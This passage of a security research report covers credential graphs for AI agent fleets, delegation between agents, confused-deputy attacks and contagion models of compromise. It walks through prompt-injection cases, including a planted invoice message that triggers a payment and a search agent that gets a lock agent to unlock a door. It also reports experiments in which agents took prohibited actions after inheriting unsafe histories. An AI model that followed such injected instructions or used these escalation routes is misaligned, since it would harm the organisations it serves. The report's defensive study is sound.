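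These arrows cover more cases than Powell's. BloodHound also draws one where a person can make an agent act with a login the person never sees, so an agent that hides its credentials from its users still belongs on the graph.

Shamir gives no figures from a customer's network, so the published examples explain how the graph works but not how common such paths are.

### The "acts as" arrow

In Shamir's main example, an employee with few permissions may use a Copilot Studio agent. The agent's maker has set it up to log in to other services with the maker's own credentials, and the maker has access to sensitive resources in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The path has three arrows:

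1. The employee may use the agent.
2. The agent acts as the maker.
3. The maker may open the Azure resources.

Each arrow looks reasonable by itself. The employee needs the agent, the maker set up the login on purpose, and the maker needs the Azure resources for work. An auditor who reviewed the employee's Azure permissions would find nothing wrong, because Azure checks the maker's permissions when the agent makes a request.

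Makers of Copilot Studio agents can choose whether an agent uses their own credentials or the user's, and Microsoft allows both by default. In its guidance for administrators, Microsoft warns that when an agent uses the maker's credentials, users might see information or perform actions that only the maker's account permits.

The "acts as" arrow can make a path look easier than it is, though. A maker supplies credentials for particular tools, and someone using the agent can do only what those tools allow. Suppose the office's payroll manager builds the pay assistant with one tool, which looks up bonuses under the manager's login. On the graph, every employee who may use the assistant is now three arrows from the payroll server. But an employee should not be able to change a colleague's bank details through the assistant, because it has no tool for that. An auditor who counted everything the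 payroll manager can open as part of each employee's reach would overestimate that reach.

The arrow is more accurate for people who can edit the agent. Shamir points out that a co-author may be able to change an agent's instructions and tools while the agent keeps using someone else's credentials. A co-author of the pay assistant might be able to add a tool that changes bank details.

A maker can also publish an agent that anyone with the link can use without logging in. If this agent acts with the maker's credentials, an anonymous caller may get access to systems that normally require a login. Shamir calls this an "anonymous-to-authenticated bridge". Either setting may be acceptable alone, and different teams may review them, so the combination can go unnoticed. An attacker here needs only the link, whereas Powell's intruder first had to take over a workstation, for instance with a malicious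 email.

Administrators can remove these arrows by forbidding agents from using their makers' credentials. Every agent in the affected environment then requires its users to log in as themselves and can do only what their accounts permit. But Microsoft says that agents running on a schedule or in the background stop working, because nobody is there to log in. The office's nightly backup needed a stored credential for the same reason.

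Some stored logins should be easier to remove. In February, Microsoft (2026) published a list of risky Copilot Studio settings that includes dormant connections using the author's login. Removing such a connection closes a route without interrupting anyone's work, if it really is dormant.

### One blueprint, many identities

Giving each agent its own identity makes logs clearer, but in Entra those identities don't have separate credentials. *Entra Agent ID* (2026), by the monitoring company Datadog, explains that an administrator can add a credential only to the agents' shared blueprint, which uses it to obtain a token for whichever agent identity is about to act. Anyone who controls the blueprint can therefore act as any of its agents.

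A blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant (one organisation's separate area of Entra). Each agent identity can also have a user account, which can have its own mailbox. Counting the blueprint principal, up to 501 identities in one tenant can depend on the same blueprint, compared with one for an ordinary application.

The number can be even higher if a software company publishes a blueprint for its customers. The company's credential then works for the agents in every customer's tenant, so an intruder at the company could act as agents at many other organisations.

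BloodHound draws an arrow from the blueprint to each of its agent identities, and from each identity to its matching Entra account. The graph shows that an intruder with the blueprint's credential could use all the agents' access, whereas a permission list might show only 250 agents with modest access each. The intruder could also choose which agent's name appeared in the logs, so the logs would be less helpful than they look.

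Whether an intruder can get from one agent to the others depends on where the organisation keeps the blueprint's credential. If it is kept in a central service, an intruder who takes over one agent may get only that agent's token. If every agent's runtime has a copy, the 250 identities offer little more protection than a shared service account.

Entra limits the damage somewhat by barring agents from some of the most powerful roles, including Global Administrator, though Datadog notes that they can still hold others, such as Exchange Administrator. Disabling a blueprint is also a convenient way to stop an attack because, according to Microsoft, it prevents all the blueprint's agents from logging in. However, this would stop the legitimate agents too.

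### What the map leaves out

SpecterOps draws an arrow only if its software can confirm the relationship. For instance, it adds an "acts as" arrow only after confirming that an agent does not work with the user's own authority. Shamir explains that Microsoft's platforms don't offer a clean way to list every relevant setting, and that SpecterOps would rather leave a relationship out than guess.

The extension currently leaves out:

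- which people share a connection;
- what access a connection gives to an identity;
- who may run a workflow without being able to edit it;
- Foundry agents and their identities, the connections inside Foundry projects, roles that apply to one project, and links between agents.

This caution makes the arrows on the graph more trustworthy, but a missing arrow doesn't show that no path exists. Suppose the pay assistant passes each question to a Power Automate workflow whose connection uses the payroll manager's login. Shamir warns about this kind of arrangement because the original user's identity may play no part in deciding what the workflow can open. The graph doesn't currently include the access that a connection gives to an identity, so the path would probably stop at the connection, and an auditor searching for a route from an ordinary employee to the payroll server could find none.

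Missing arrows affect Powell's measures differently. If the existing arrows are correct, reach on an incomplete graph is a minimum, because adding an arrow can never reduce the number of systems a point leads to. Escalation liability and gatekeeper scores can be too high or too low. A missing arrow might hide a route through a gatekeeper, which makes its score too low, or a shorter route around it, which makes its score too high.

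Better access to Microsoft's settings would fill only some of these gaps. An MCP server that reuses earlier approvals can accept or reject an agent's request depending on who called it before. Huang and colleagues point out that nobody can determine from the code alone whether such a server will accept a request.

Official documentation can also be wrong about what a role permits. Microsoft's Agent ID Administrator role was supposed to control only agent-related objects. *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* (2026), from the security company Silverfort, reports that someone with this role could take over service principals, the accounts that applications use in Entra. A graph based on the documentation would have had no arrow from the role to those accounts.

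Permissions can be hard to see even when they work as intended. Agents can inherit permissions from a blueprint, but Datadog notes that these appear only when Entra issues a token and are not visible on the agent identity. An auditor who checked each agent separately would miss them.

The graph also has to be updated as the agents change. Surapani and colleagues point out that some agents exist only briefly, and that what an agent can do depends partly on which tools are registered at the time. An auditor might therefore find that an agent has disappeared or gained a new tool since the last update.

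### Joining graphs of different platforms

Agents often connect systems from several suppliers, so a map of one platform may contain only part of a path. SpecterOps was working on this problem before it added agents. In *Taming the Attack Graph*, Crandell (2025) treats each platform as its own graph and looks for arrows between them.

The difficulty came up during a red-team exercise. Crandell's team had gained administrator access to an organisation's account on GitHub, where developers store code. A GitHub service searched the organisation's code for credentials that developers had included by mistake, and its alerts displayed them in full. Some still worked, and one gave the team the Google cloud access it needed. The same alerts could have contained credentials for many other platforms, so it was unclear how to draw the service on a graph.

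One of Crandell's colleagues called it a "credential watering hole", a single place with credentials for many systems. Other examples are password vaults, shared folders and wikis. An MCP server that stores tokens for many users and services seems to qualify too.

Crandell suggests two ways to draw such a place. The first makes each alert a point, with an arrow to the one account that its credential opens. The second collapses each platform into a single point.

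These choices make the graph easier to read, but they also change the scores. Suppose a store contains 100 working credentials for 100 accounts on four platforms, and the accounts lead nowhere else. If the store is a single point, it has 100 descendants. Splitting it into 100 alerts gives it 200, because the alerts count too, and merging each platform's accounts into one point gives it four. An intruder could do the same things in all three cases, so an auditor can compare reach between two graphs only if both treat such stores the same way.

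Collapsing a platform into one point can also create false paths. A stolen credential might open a minor account on Google's cloud, while a different account there has access to a production database elsewhere. If all of Google's cloud is one point, the graph shows a path from the stolen credential to the database, even if the minor account can't reach the other one. Crandell justifies collapsing on the grounds that someone who controls a platform's highest administrator can treat the whole platform as one point. That is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to an intruder with an ordinary account.

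By March 2026, SpecterOps was offering customers early access to a joined graph that included GitHub and Okta, a service that lets employees log in to many applications with one account. SpecterOps' *Attack Paths Don’t Stop at Identity Providers* (2026) gives the example of Cynthia, an engineer whose job requires broad access to the company's code. On a graph of GitHub alone, her access looks normal. Adding Okta shows that her GitHub login depends on an Okta account, and adding the company's Windows network shows that the Okta account depends on a Windows one. The group of ordinary users on that network has a path to the Windows account, so an intruder who took over almost any employee's account could eventually reach the code.

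The July release put agents and Amazon's cloud service, AWS, on the same graph. Kohler counts more than 20 resource types and over 150 kinds of relationship for AWS alone. But Kohler says defenders can follow paths between platforms only where the connecting relationships "are present and modeled", so the gaps in the agent extension also limit the combined graph.

### Maps from other companies and researchers

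Microsoft maps agents in its security software, Defender. In January, Microsoft (2026) described a path from a programming interface exposed to the internet, through an agent, to sensitive data. Defender also identifies coordinator agents, which direct other agents, because an intruder who takes one over may be able to control the agents under it. Defender classifies coordinators by their role, without needing to count the paths through them.

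In May, Microsoft (2026) announced a map for agents on employees' computers, due in preview the following month. It would show each agent's device, MCP servers, associated identities and the cloud resources those identities can reach. This comes close to measuring one agent's reach, but Microsoft didn't say in the announcement whether the map includes resources at the end of a longer chain of credentials.

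Several smaller companies offer similar maps. Veza maps who can use or manage a Copilot Studio agent and what the agent can reach. Pillar Security's *RedGraph* combines a map with simulated attacks. Netwrix's *Exporting AIHound Data to BloodHound CE* describes a graph of the credentials that AI tools store, which is the closest of these to Powell's interest in credentials left on machines.

Academic researchers have mostly mapped how agents influence each other. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) adapts MulVAL, a program that works out possible attacks from a list of facts and rules. The facts include which agents receive a user's input, which tools they have, and how they exchange data. A rule might be that an attacker who can influence one agent can also influence a second agent that receives its output. Gandhi and colleagues used the method to map attacks on a trip planner and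 an automatic email responder.

Their list of facts about an application doesn't include credentials. It therefore wouldn't connect two agents that shared a service account but exchanged no data, even though an intruder might be able to use one agent's credential to impersonate the other.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) builds its graph while the agents are working. In its example, a user asks one agent to read a text message, and the message contains an instruction to have a second agent uninstall an app. When the first agent passes the instruction on, the system adds a point for the second agent and an arrow to it. The system clears the graph at the end of each round. A graph like this could help stop an attack in progress, but an auditor also needs to know about routes that nobody has used yet.

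| Map | Points | Arrows |
|---|---|---|
| SpecterOps (BloodHound) | Agents, identities, blueprints, workflows, connections | Who can use or control something, and whose login it acts with |
| Microsoft (Defender) | Exposed interfaces, agents, sensitive data | Steps an attacker could take |
| Veza | Agents, users, teams, roles, data, workflows, MCP servers | Who can use or manage an agent, and what it can reach |
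| Pillar Security | Agents, tools, MCP servers, data access, permissions | Connections between them |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Agents, with their tools and outside services | Messages and data flows |
| *Taming Various Privilege Escalation* | Users, agents, tools, databases | Messages and tool calls that have taken place |

### Whether anyone has calculated Powell's measures

None of this work calculates reach, escalation liability or gatekeeper scores for an agent fleet's credentials, and no other published study appears to do so. A few sources come close to calculating one of these measures.

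*SoK* (2025), a survey of research on agents' permissions, discusses the "blast radius" of a harmful action. One definition it cites is all the resources someone can access within a permission graph. This is much the same as reach, but the survey uses it as one of several ways to judge an action's severity and doesn't apply it to a fleet's credentials.

The nearest thing to a gatekeeper score is in *MAS-Shield* (2025), a system that selects important agents for closer checking. It gives each agent a new score in every round of a conversation:

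$$\text{importance}=\text{degree}+\text{betweenness}+\text{closeness}$$

An agent's degree is the share of other agents it is directly linked to, and its closeness is higher when the other agents are fewer steps away. The system adjusts each value for the number of agents, then checks a fixed proportion of the agents, starting with those that score highest.

*MAS-Shield* uses betweenness, as Powell's gatekeeper score does, but calculates it on a graph of messages between agents. An agent that passes on most of the messages would score high even if it had no credentials. The only agent with a credential for the payroll server could score low because it rarely communicates with the others. *MAS-Shield*'s score also isn't calculated for a particular target, as Powell's is.

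Commercial products may already calculate something similar. Kohler writes that BloodHound helps defenders find the "choke point" that breaks a path, and Microsoft's general guide to its exposure-management software describes choke points "through which many attack paths flow". Since BloodHound now includes agents in its main graph, its existing scores may well cover them. But neither company's description includes a score for an agent or a test of whether intruders use the routes the software rates as important.

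None of these maps includes a close equivalent of escalation liability. An "acts as" arrow often leads from an account with little access to one with much more. Powell measured this kind of step, but Shamir doesn't calculate how many more systems an intruder would gain from it.

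## How does delegation between agents change what an account can reach?

Delegation can increase or reduce an agent's reach. By asking other agents for help, an agent may be able to change systems that its own credentials don't open. But if every agent passes on only part of its authority, the last agent in a chain can do less than the first. That limit is hard to enforce, because the credential that reaches the final system often doesn't show who started the task or what they allowed.

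### What goes missing along the way

Surapani and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical case in which a user asks an orchestrator agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the messages contains text from an attacker.

| Step | What happens | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks for a summary | Nothing yet, but the limit to reading exists only in the wording of the request |
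| 2 | The orchestrator reads the attacker's message | The separation between the user's instructions and other people's text |
| 3 | The text asks for a payment, or for someone to forward data | The fact that this request didn't come from the user |
| 4 | The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent | The limit to reading |
| 5 | The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays | The user's name, if the credential identifies only the program |
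| 6 | The payment service checks the credential and accepts it | Any sign that the attacker's message caused the payment |

Nobody steals a credential in this example, and every login succeeds. The user wanted the agents only to read, but no credential carried that limit to the payment service. An ordinary OAuth token can restrict a program to reading files, but it doesn't record which files the task concerns, who may receive the results or when the task ends.

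Some tokens name the user and the agent in separate fields. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) notes that the token exchange standard also allows a nested list of agents. However, a token can list every agent in the chain and still give the last one all the permissions of the first. Other systems also have to be able to check the list, but according to *AI Identity*, no production-ready standard lets every service along a longer chain trace the authority back to a person.

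The reliability of a delegation record depends on who signs it. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares several ways to record delegation between organisations. If only the organisation receiving the task signs the record, an intruder with that organisation's key can invent a delegation that never took place. Requiring the delegating organisation to sign as well prevents this.

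Researchers have built some of the missing pieces. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) adds signed requests to Google's A2A protocol and keeps the current caller's identity separate from the authority it inherited. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a token that gains a signed block at each delegation, and each block can only narrow what the token permits. In a multi-agent system running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the tokens added 2.35 milliseconds, less than 0.1% of the total time, and the software rejected all 600 attempted attacks. Getting every tool server to check the tokens is probably a bigger obstacle than speed.

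### Login records and delegated requests

Each login record behind Powell's graph connects one person to one machine for a definite period, so an investigator can trace a change to a session and the session to a person.

A request that passes through agents has no single session of this kind. The orchestrator, the sub-agent and the tool server may each log in separately, and the tool server's session with the payroll server may stay open for weeks while it handles requests from many people. Completing a task doesn't end the session and, as Surapani and colleagues note, a token can remain valid afterward.

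To reconstruct what happened, an investigator would need the original task and its limits, which an agent in the middle may have shortened or left out. All the intermediate logs would also have to survive. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which 28% of organisations said they could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

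A graph of the office's new system built from login records would show that the tool server holds a credential for the payroll server, but not which agents can ask the tool server to use that credential or which employees can ask those agents. It would give the tool server's own reach correctly but understate its gatekeeper score and the reach of those agents and employees.

### The confused deputy

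A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its authority for something they aren't authorized to do. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler had permission to write to its own directory so that it could save usage statistics, but the directory also held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging output, and when one of them gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it.

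The user had no permission to change the billing records and never obtained a credential for them. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having "authority stemming from two sources", its own and the user's, with no way to say which it was using. Tymshare first let programs switch between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The user would then have had to supply a capability for the output file, and nobody could supply one for the billing records without already having access to them.

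Agents are in a similar position. The office's pay assistant may have the payroll manager's login while handling a request from an ordinary employee, an arrangement that BloodHound's graph marks with an "acts as" arrow. But the compiler followed fixed rules, whereas Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent's decision depends on the text it has read and can vary. They add that the harmful request may be inside a document instead of coming from the user.

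*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (January 2026) demonstrates the problem between agents. In its example, a user installs a search agent from an unverified source. The search agent can't open the front door, but it can message another agent that controls the lock. Following hidden instructions, it asks the lock agent to unlock the door, and the lock agent complies. The result was the same with a benign search agent that had read a malicious web page. Powell's rule for arrows would also miss this route.

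Their defence, SEAgent, labels each agent and data source as trusted or unverified, and each tool by how much harm it could do. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks whether the path of messages leading to it breaks a rule. One rule blocks any path from an unverified agent to a tool above the lowest level of sensitivity, however many trusted agents are in between. The search agent's request therefore fails even though it arrives through the lock agent.

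The researchers tested SEAgent on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two collections of tasks with malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. No attack succeeded against SEAgent on either collection. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and 0.8% of the time against an earlier defence called IsolateGPT. In a separate test on harmless tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks that needed three or more tools, about 5% of such tasks, and none that needed one or two.

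These results are for single agents. The researchers had no large benchmark for confused deputies, so they showed only that SEAgent would stop their own example. They ran tasks with five and nine agents, but left out the labels and rules and measured mainly speed, cost and whether the agents finished the work, so it is unclear how often the rules would block legitimate cooperation.

If the office labelled its email as unverified, SEAgent could stop the false payment in the invoice example, but the same rule would stop an agent from paying a genuine invoice that arrived by email. The office could have SEAgent ask a person instead of blocking the payment, but that person would have to recognise the false payment.

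### Limits that can only shrink

In *Bounded Agents*, from August 2026, Muruaga assumes that an attacker may control an agent completely and tries to limit the damage. When a person starts a task, software outside the language model creates a signed record of what the agents may do. At each delegation, this software keeps only the permissions that the delegating agent has and that the receiving agent's role allows.

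The record also has a budget for risk. The organisation gives each resource a "blast" value between 0 and 1 and sets a ceiling on how much a chain of agents may use. An agent's maximal blast radius is the set of resources that it has permission to use and can still afford:

$$BR_{\max}(p_i)=R(S(p_i))\cap\{r:\text{blast}(r)\le\beta_{\max}(p_i)-\beta_{\text{consumed}}(p_i)\}$$

Here pᵢ is the agent's position in the chain, S is its permissions, and R(S) is the resources those permissions cover. β_max is the ceiling, and β_consumed is how much the chain has used so far.

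Suppose the office's orchestrator may open the staff directory (0.1), the bonus records (0.3) and employees' bank details (0.8), and has a ceiling of 0.9. All three are in its blast radius at first, although opening all of them would exceed the ceiling. After it opens the bonus records, it has 0.6 left, which is too little to open the bank details. It then delegates to a sub-agent that has a ceiling of 0.5 and may open only the directory and the bonus records. The sub-agent inherits the 0.3 already used, so it has 0.2 left and only the directory is in its blast radius.

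Muruaga proves that this set can never grow from one agent to the next:

$$BR_{\max}(p_i)\subseteq BR_{\max}(p_{i-1})$$

The theorem holds because delegation can't add permissions, raise the ceiling or lower the amount used. A delegate therefore can't reach any resource that its delegator couldn't. It may still reach all the same ones, so an organisation that gives every sub-agent the orchestrator's full permissions and ceiling satisfies the theorem but gains very little from it.

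The result depends on several conditions:

- Software that the agents don't control narrows the permissions at each delegation.
- Each delegate inherits at least the amount of risk that its delegator has used.
- Each resource has the same blast value throughout the chain.
- Every agent has its own identity, which the software can verify.
- Every action goes through a gateway outside the language model, and an intruder can't take over the gateway or the records behind it.

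A static credential that ten agents share doesn't meet these conditions. Whoever has it can use all its permissions, so a sub-agent with a copy can do everything the orchestrator can. The target system can't tell the agents apart, and the credential doesn't record how much risk they have already used. An agent can also bypass the gateway by sending the credential to the target itself.

The office could keep its shared account if the gateway alone held the credential and each agent had to identify itself to the gateway. The theorem could then apply to every request that went through the gateway. But those requests would still reach the payroll server under one account with all its permissions, and an intruder who took over the gateway could use them.

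The maximal blast radius is also narrower than Powell's idea of reach, because it doesn't follow credentials from one system to the next. If someone had left an administrator's password in the staff directory, the sub-agent could read it and might use it elsewhere. The maximal blast radius would include the directory but not the systems that the password opened.

Muruaga tested the software on 99 scripted chains of two to eight delegations, and it correctly allowed 23 and refused 76. Larger tests mainly measured another part of the design, which forbids combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential document and then emailing someone outside the company. Muruaga inserted the harmful action directly into AgentDojo tasks to represent an agent under an attacker's control. Attempts to send data out succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the defence, depending on the setting, and in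 none with it.

The defence was much weaker against single harmful actions that the agent had permission to take. On InjecAgent, 60% of these still succeeded. The defence also depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations, as removing one let 40% of data thefts through. In ordinary use, it lowered the share of tasks that agents completed by 8.6 percentage points if a simulated person could approve risky actions and by 13.9 points if nobody could. All the benchmarks were synthetic, and Muruaga had no data from a company using the system.

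### Checking the path behind each request

An agent may work for several people with different permissions. The office's payroll sub-agent could receive one request from the payroll manager, who can change bank details, and another from an employee who can only read about a bonus. If the payroll server checks only the sub-agent's account, it gives both requests the same authority.

Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, instead check each request against the particular series of delegations behind it. Suppose user U delegates to agent A, A to B, and B to C. If s is the set of permissions passed on at each step, the limits on C are:

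$$E_C(t)\subseteq D_C\subseteq s_{U,A}\cap s_{A,B}\cap s_{B,C}$$

D is the most that C may do through this path, and E is what C may do at time t. Every step in the path must permit an action, so the sub-agent can't change bank details for the employee just because it may do so for the manager. C also can't choose a different path to avoid a restriction.

When delegation is properly limited, each step from one agent to the next leaves the permissions unchanged or removes some. On a credential graph, by contrast, an intruder who moves from A to B to C can keep the access gained at each step, so a longer path may open more systems. An auditor who drew delegations as ordinary credential arrows could therefore greatly overestimate what the last agent can do.

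E can contain fewer permissions than D because an agent may become less trustworthy during a task while its credentials stay valid. *SoK* calls this a mismatch between trust and authorization. In an example from Khan and Syed, C normally has permission to read and write a resource. If a monitor reports a security problem at A, the policy still lets C read but refuses its write requests, even though C's own credentials haven't changed. The system also refuses the request if it needs A's status and can't get it. A problem at C can restrict the work that depends on C without restricting A's other tasks.

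Khan and Syed prove that these rules never give an agent more than its path allows, provided that the delegation records are genuine and every request goes through the checks. They haven't tested the design experimentally. It also relies on another system to detect problems with an agent, and a late or mistaken report could let a harmful request through.

### Withdrawing authority

Organisations also have to revoke permissions, and a map of who can reach what doesn't contain enough information to do this correctly. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives two cases that look identical until someone loses a permission. In both, the organisation authorises Agent 1 to export data, and Agent 1 passes this authority to Agent 2.

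| Permissions granted | Can Agent 2 export now? | Can it export after the organisation withdraws Agent 1's authority? |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation to Agent 1, Agent 1 to Agent 2 | Yes | No |
| The same two, plus organisation to Agent 2 | Yes | Yes |

In both cases, the organisation can reach both agents and Agent 1 can reach Agent 2. Agent 1 is a strict gatekeeper only in the first case, where every path to Agent 2 passes through it. In the second, the direct grant bypasses Agent 1.

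Choi and colleagues prove that the number of cases like this grows extremely quickly. They arrange the organisation and N agents in a chain, then add direct grants that skip over some of the agents. There are N(N − 1)/2 possible shortcuts, and none changes who can reach whom, but each can matter after the organisation withdraws other grants. One pattern of reach can therefore hide at least this many different situations for a single permission:

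$$2^{N(N-1)/2}$$

With ten agents there are 45 possible shortcuts and about 35 trillion combinations of them. The record can still be small, because a list of the direct grants is enough, and for ten agents it needs only 100 yes-or-no entries per permission. But an auditor who saved only each agent's reach would lack the information to predict what withdrawing a grant would do.

The researchers also tested whether language models could track such changes. They used pairs of histories with opposite correct answers and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both right. With the full history, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answered 30 of 32 pairs correctly. The researchers also tried short extracts, but these were identical within each pair, so no model could have used them to tell the two histories apart. GPT-5.6 answered no pairs correctly from the extracts.

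Models did worse when they had to maintain the record themselves. Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 answered 57 and 61 of 96 pairs correctly using their own notes, compared with 94 and 88 when they were given an exact record. In another test, Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions with a system that could only advise it, and all eight took effect. It also attempted eight with a system that could block it, and none took effect. These results support keeping the record and the final decision outside the model, although all the histories were synthetic.

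*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a design that can withdraw one delegation and leave an agent's access in place if another independent path still supports it. This gives the right result in both cases in the table. But even when the delegation record is correct, if Agent 2 has a copy of a shared password, it can keep using the password on any system that accepts it until someone changes it.

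### Run-time limits and graph audits

The evidence for these designs varies considerably, and most of it comes from proofs and benchmarks.

| Design | Proved | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* | Its memory system doesn't add new ways to attack agents | Benchmarks for single agents; one type of example for confused deputies |
| Muruaga | A delegate's limit stays within its delegator's | Scripted chains and synthetic benchmarks |
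| Khan and Syed | A request can't exceed the authority of its path | Worked examples only |
| Choi and colleagues | Equal reach can hide different results of a withdrawal | Synthetic histories |

Companies can already use simpler controls. Surapani and colleagues describe how Amazon's cloud service limits agents to certain groups of actions, Google's assigns a credential to each tool, and Microsoft's gives programs identities with particular roles. These controls reduce the number of systems an agent's credential opens, so an auditor could show them on a graph by removing arrows. But Surapani and colleagues say the controls don't preserve the full chain of delegation or connect a request to the user's task.

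The newer designs are harder to draw on a credential graph because an arrow is either present or absent, while their permissions can depend on the circumstances. Muruaga's gateway might let an agent send an email before it reads a confidential document but block emails afterwards. Agent-ZTA might allow a request from the payroll manager but refuse the same request from an employee. An auditor who drew an arrow for every action that was ever possible would overstate reach, but drawing only the currently possible actions would miss routes that open later.

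These designs limit what agents can do through a gateway while a task is running, but a graph audit can also find access that already exists elsewhere. In the office, an agent might be allowed to read only one employee's bonus through the gateway. If the same agent could also enter the file server, it could take the backup account's password and log in to the payroll server directly. The gateway could not record or block that login.

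## Does compromise spread among agents as the contagion models assume?

Powell's contagion model assumes that an intruder moves only by using credentials, that every attempt succeeds, and that the infection spreads to one machine at a time. None of these assumptions holds reliably for AI agents. An agent can pass on a harmful instruction without giving anyone a credential, the agent that receives it may refuse, and a single document or faulty update can affect many agents.

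Most of the evidence comes from simulations and small experiments, and it concerns three different things that can spread.

| What spreads | What happens at the next agent | What a credential graph contains |
|---|---|---|
| An error | The agent repeats or relies on a false claim | Nothing about it |
| Persuasion | The agent takes a harmful action with its own permissions | The agent's permissions, but not the message that led to the action |
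| A stolen credential | An intruder logs in to another system | The route |

None of the experiments below followed a stolen credential from one agent to another. They can reveal routes that Powell's model leaves out, but they don't test how well it describes credential theft.

### A second layer made of messages

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve, take much of their mathematics from the study of financial crises. Their preliminary paper from August 2026, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, describes a fleet as two graphs of the same agents. In the technical layer, a link means that compromise can pass between two agents through a shared credential or tool. In the "semantic" layer, a link means that one agent can give another text to read. A compromised agent can use such a link to persuade a second agent to do harm with the second agent's own permissions, making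 it a confused deputy.

Suppose each agent has an average of c technical links, and compromise crosses each link with probability q. The branching ratio, β = cq, is roughly the number of agents each compromised agent goes on to compromise early in an outbreak. With four links and a 20% chance on each, the ratio is 0.8, so each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak soon dies out. Above 1, the rounds can grow and a small outbreak can become large, so β = 1 is the percolation threshold in this model.

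Above the threshold, a large outbreak reaches a share S of the fleet, where

$$S = 1 - e^{-\beta S}$$

If a share S of the fleet is compromised, an average of βS links carry the compromise to any given agent. The agent escapes if none do, which has probability e^(−βS).

Messages add to the branching ratio. If each agent has c′ message links, and an agent that receives a harmful request accepts it with probability p, the combined ratio is

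$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = cq + c'p$$

Nagaraj and Lee kept the technical layer at 0.8, safely below the threshold, and increased the strength of the message layer.

| Technical layer (cq) | Message layer (c′p) | Combined ratio | Share of the fleet in a large outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | No large outbreak |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | No large outbreak |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 64% |

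An organisation that checked only shared credentials and tools would conclude its fleet was safe in all four cases. But a large outbreak isn't certain even above the threshold. At a combined ratio of 1.2, a single compromised agent has about a 31% chance of starting one, and otherwise the compromise reaches only a few agents.

Nagaraj and Lee chose the parameters to illustrate how the model behaves and did not measure them in a real fleet. Their simulations of 4,000 agents matched the formula closely, but used the same assumptions.

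### Why dividing the technical layer may not contain an outbreak

A common defence is to divide a network into isolated groups. In the model, dividing a fleet into m equal groups limits an outbreak that starts in one place to a share S/m of the fleet. At a branching ratio of 2, a large outbreak reaches 80% of an undivided fleet, 20% of one with four groups and 5% of one with sixteen. (An attacker who can start in every group at once still gets the full 80%.)

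This limit no longer holds if agents in different groups can send each other messages. When c′p is above 1, messages alone can sustain a large outbreak, however many groups there are. If c′p is 1.2, such an outbreak would reach at least 31% of the fleet.

A weaker message layer can also make the division ineffective. In the example with ratios of 0.8 and 0.4, suppose each agent keeps the same number of technical links, but only within its own group. Messages can still carry the compromise into other groups, where the technical links spread it further. The combined ratio remains 1.2, so with large groups the outbreak reaches 31% of the fleet, as before. Removing technical links would help more than rearranging them, because it would lower cq.

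Even if the office gave every agent a separate service account, a compromised agent could still ask the payroll sub-agent to change someone's bank details. Nagaraj and Lee suggest restricting which agents can address each other, helping agents distinguish their user's instructions from other agents' text, and not letting a request from another agent carry the user's authority.

Adding the two ratios is correct only if a persuaded agent can spread the compromise through both layers. If it can only persuade others, the threshold depends on the larger ratio, and the fleet with ratios of 0.8 and 0.4 is safe. Nagaraj and Lee think the combined ratio is usually more realistic in a shared workspace, where the harmful action often involves writing something that other agents will read. This is less clear for credentials, because a payroll agent persuaded to change bank details hasn't given anyone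 its login.

The model also places links at random and assumes that each one transmits the compromise independently of the others, which doesn't fit a shared account. If thirty agents share an account, each is linked to 29 others, and the branching ratio passes 1 once each link has more than about a 3.4% chance of transmitting the compromise. But a stolen password would normally work for all thirty or for none. Because links are random, few agents in the model have many more connections than average, so it is of little use for studying gatekeepers.

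### Agents that inherit unsafe work

Experiments can measure how often an agent accepts a harmful request. In September, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment at the Chinese technology company Tencent. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, they tested whether an agent that behaves well on normal tasks would continue unsafe work that another agent had apparently begun.

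The researchers wrote 20 scenarios in areas such as software releases, medical privacy and refunds. In each scenario, an agent received either a normal task, a direct request for a prohibited action, or an unsafe work history to continue. A model with weakened safeguards had produced the histories. The researchers counted harm only if a log that the tested agent couldn't alter showed that the agent itself had carried out the prohibited action.

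| Model | Normal task | Direct request | Inherited unsafe history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Agents took prohibited actions in 0–5% of normal tasks and 40–95% of tasks with an inherited history. The comparison with direct requests is more informative, because both conditions had the same harmful goal. GLM-5.3 carried out 20% of the direct requests but 55% of the same actions after inheriting a history, so an organisation that tested only whether agents refuse malicious requests would underestimate the risk. Qwen carried out almost all of the direct requests, so an inherited history could not raise its rate much.

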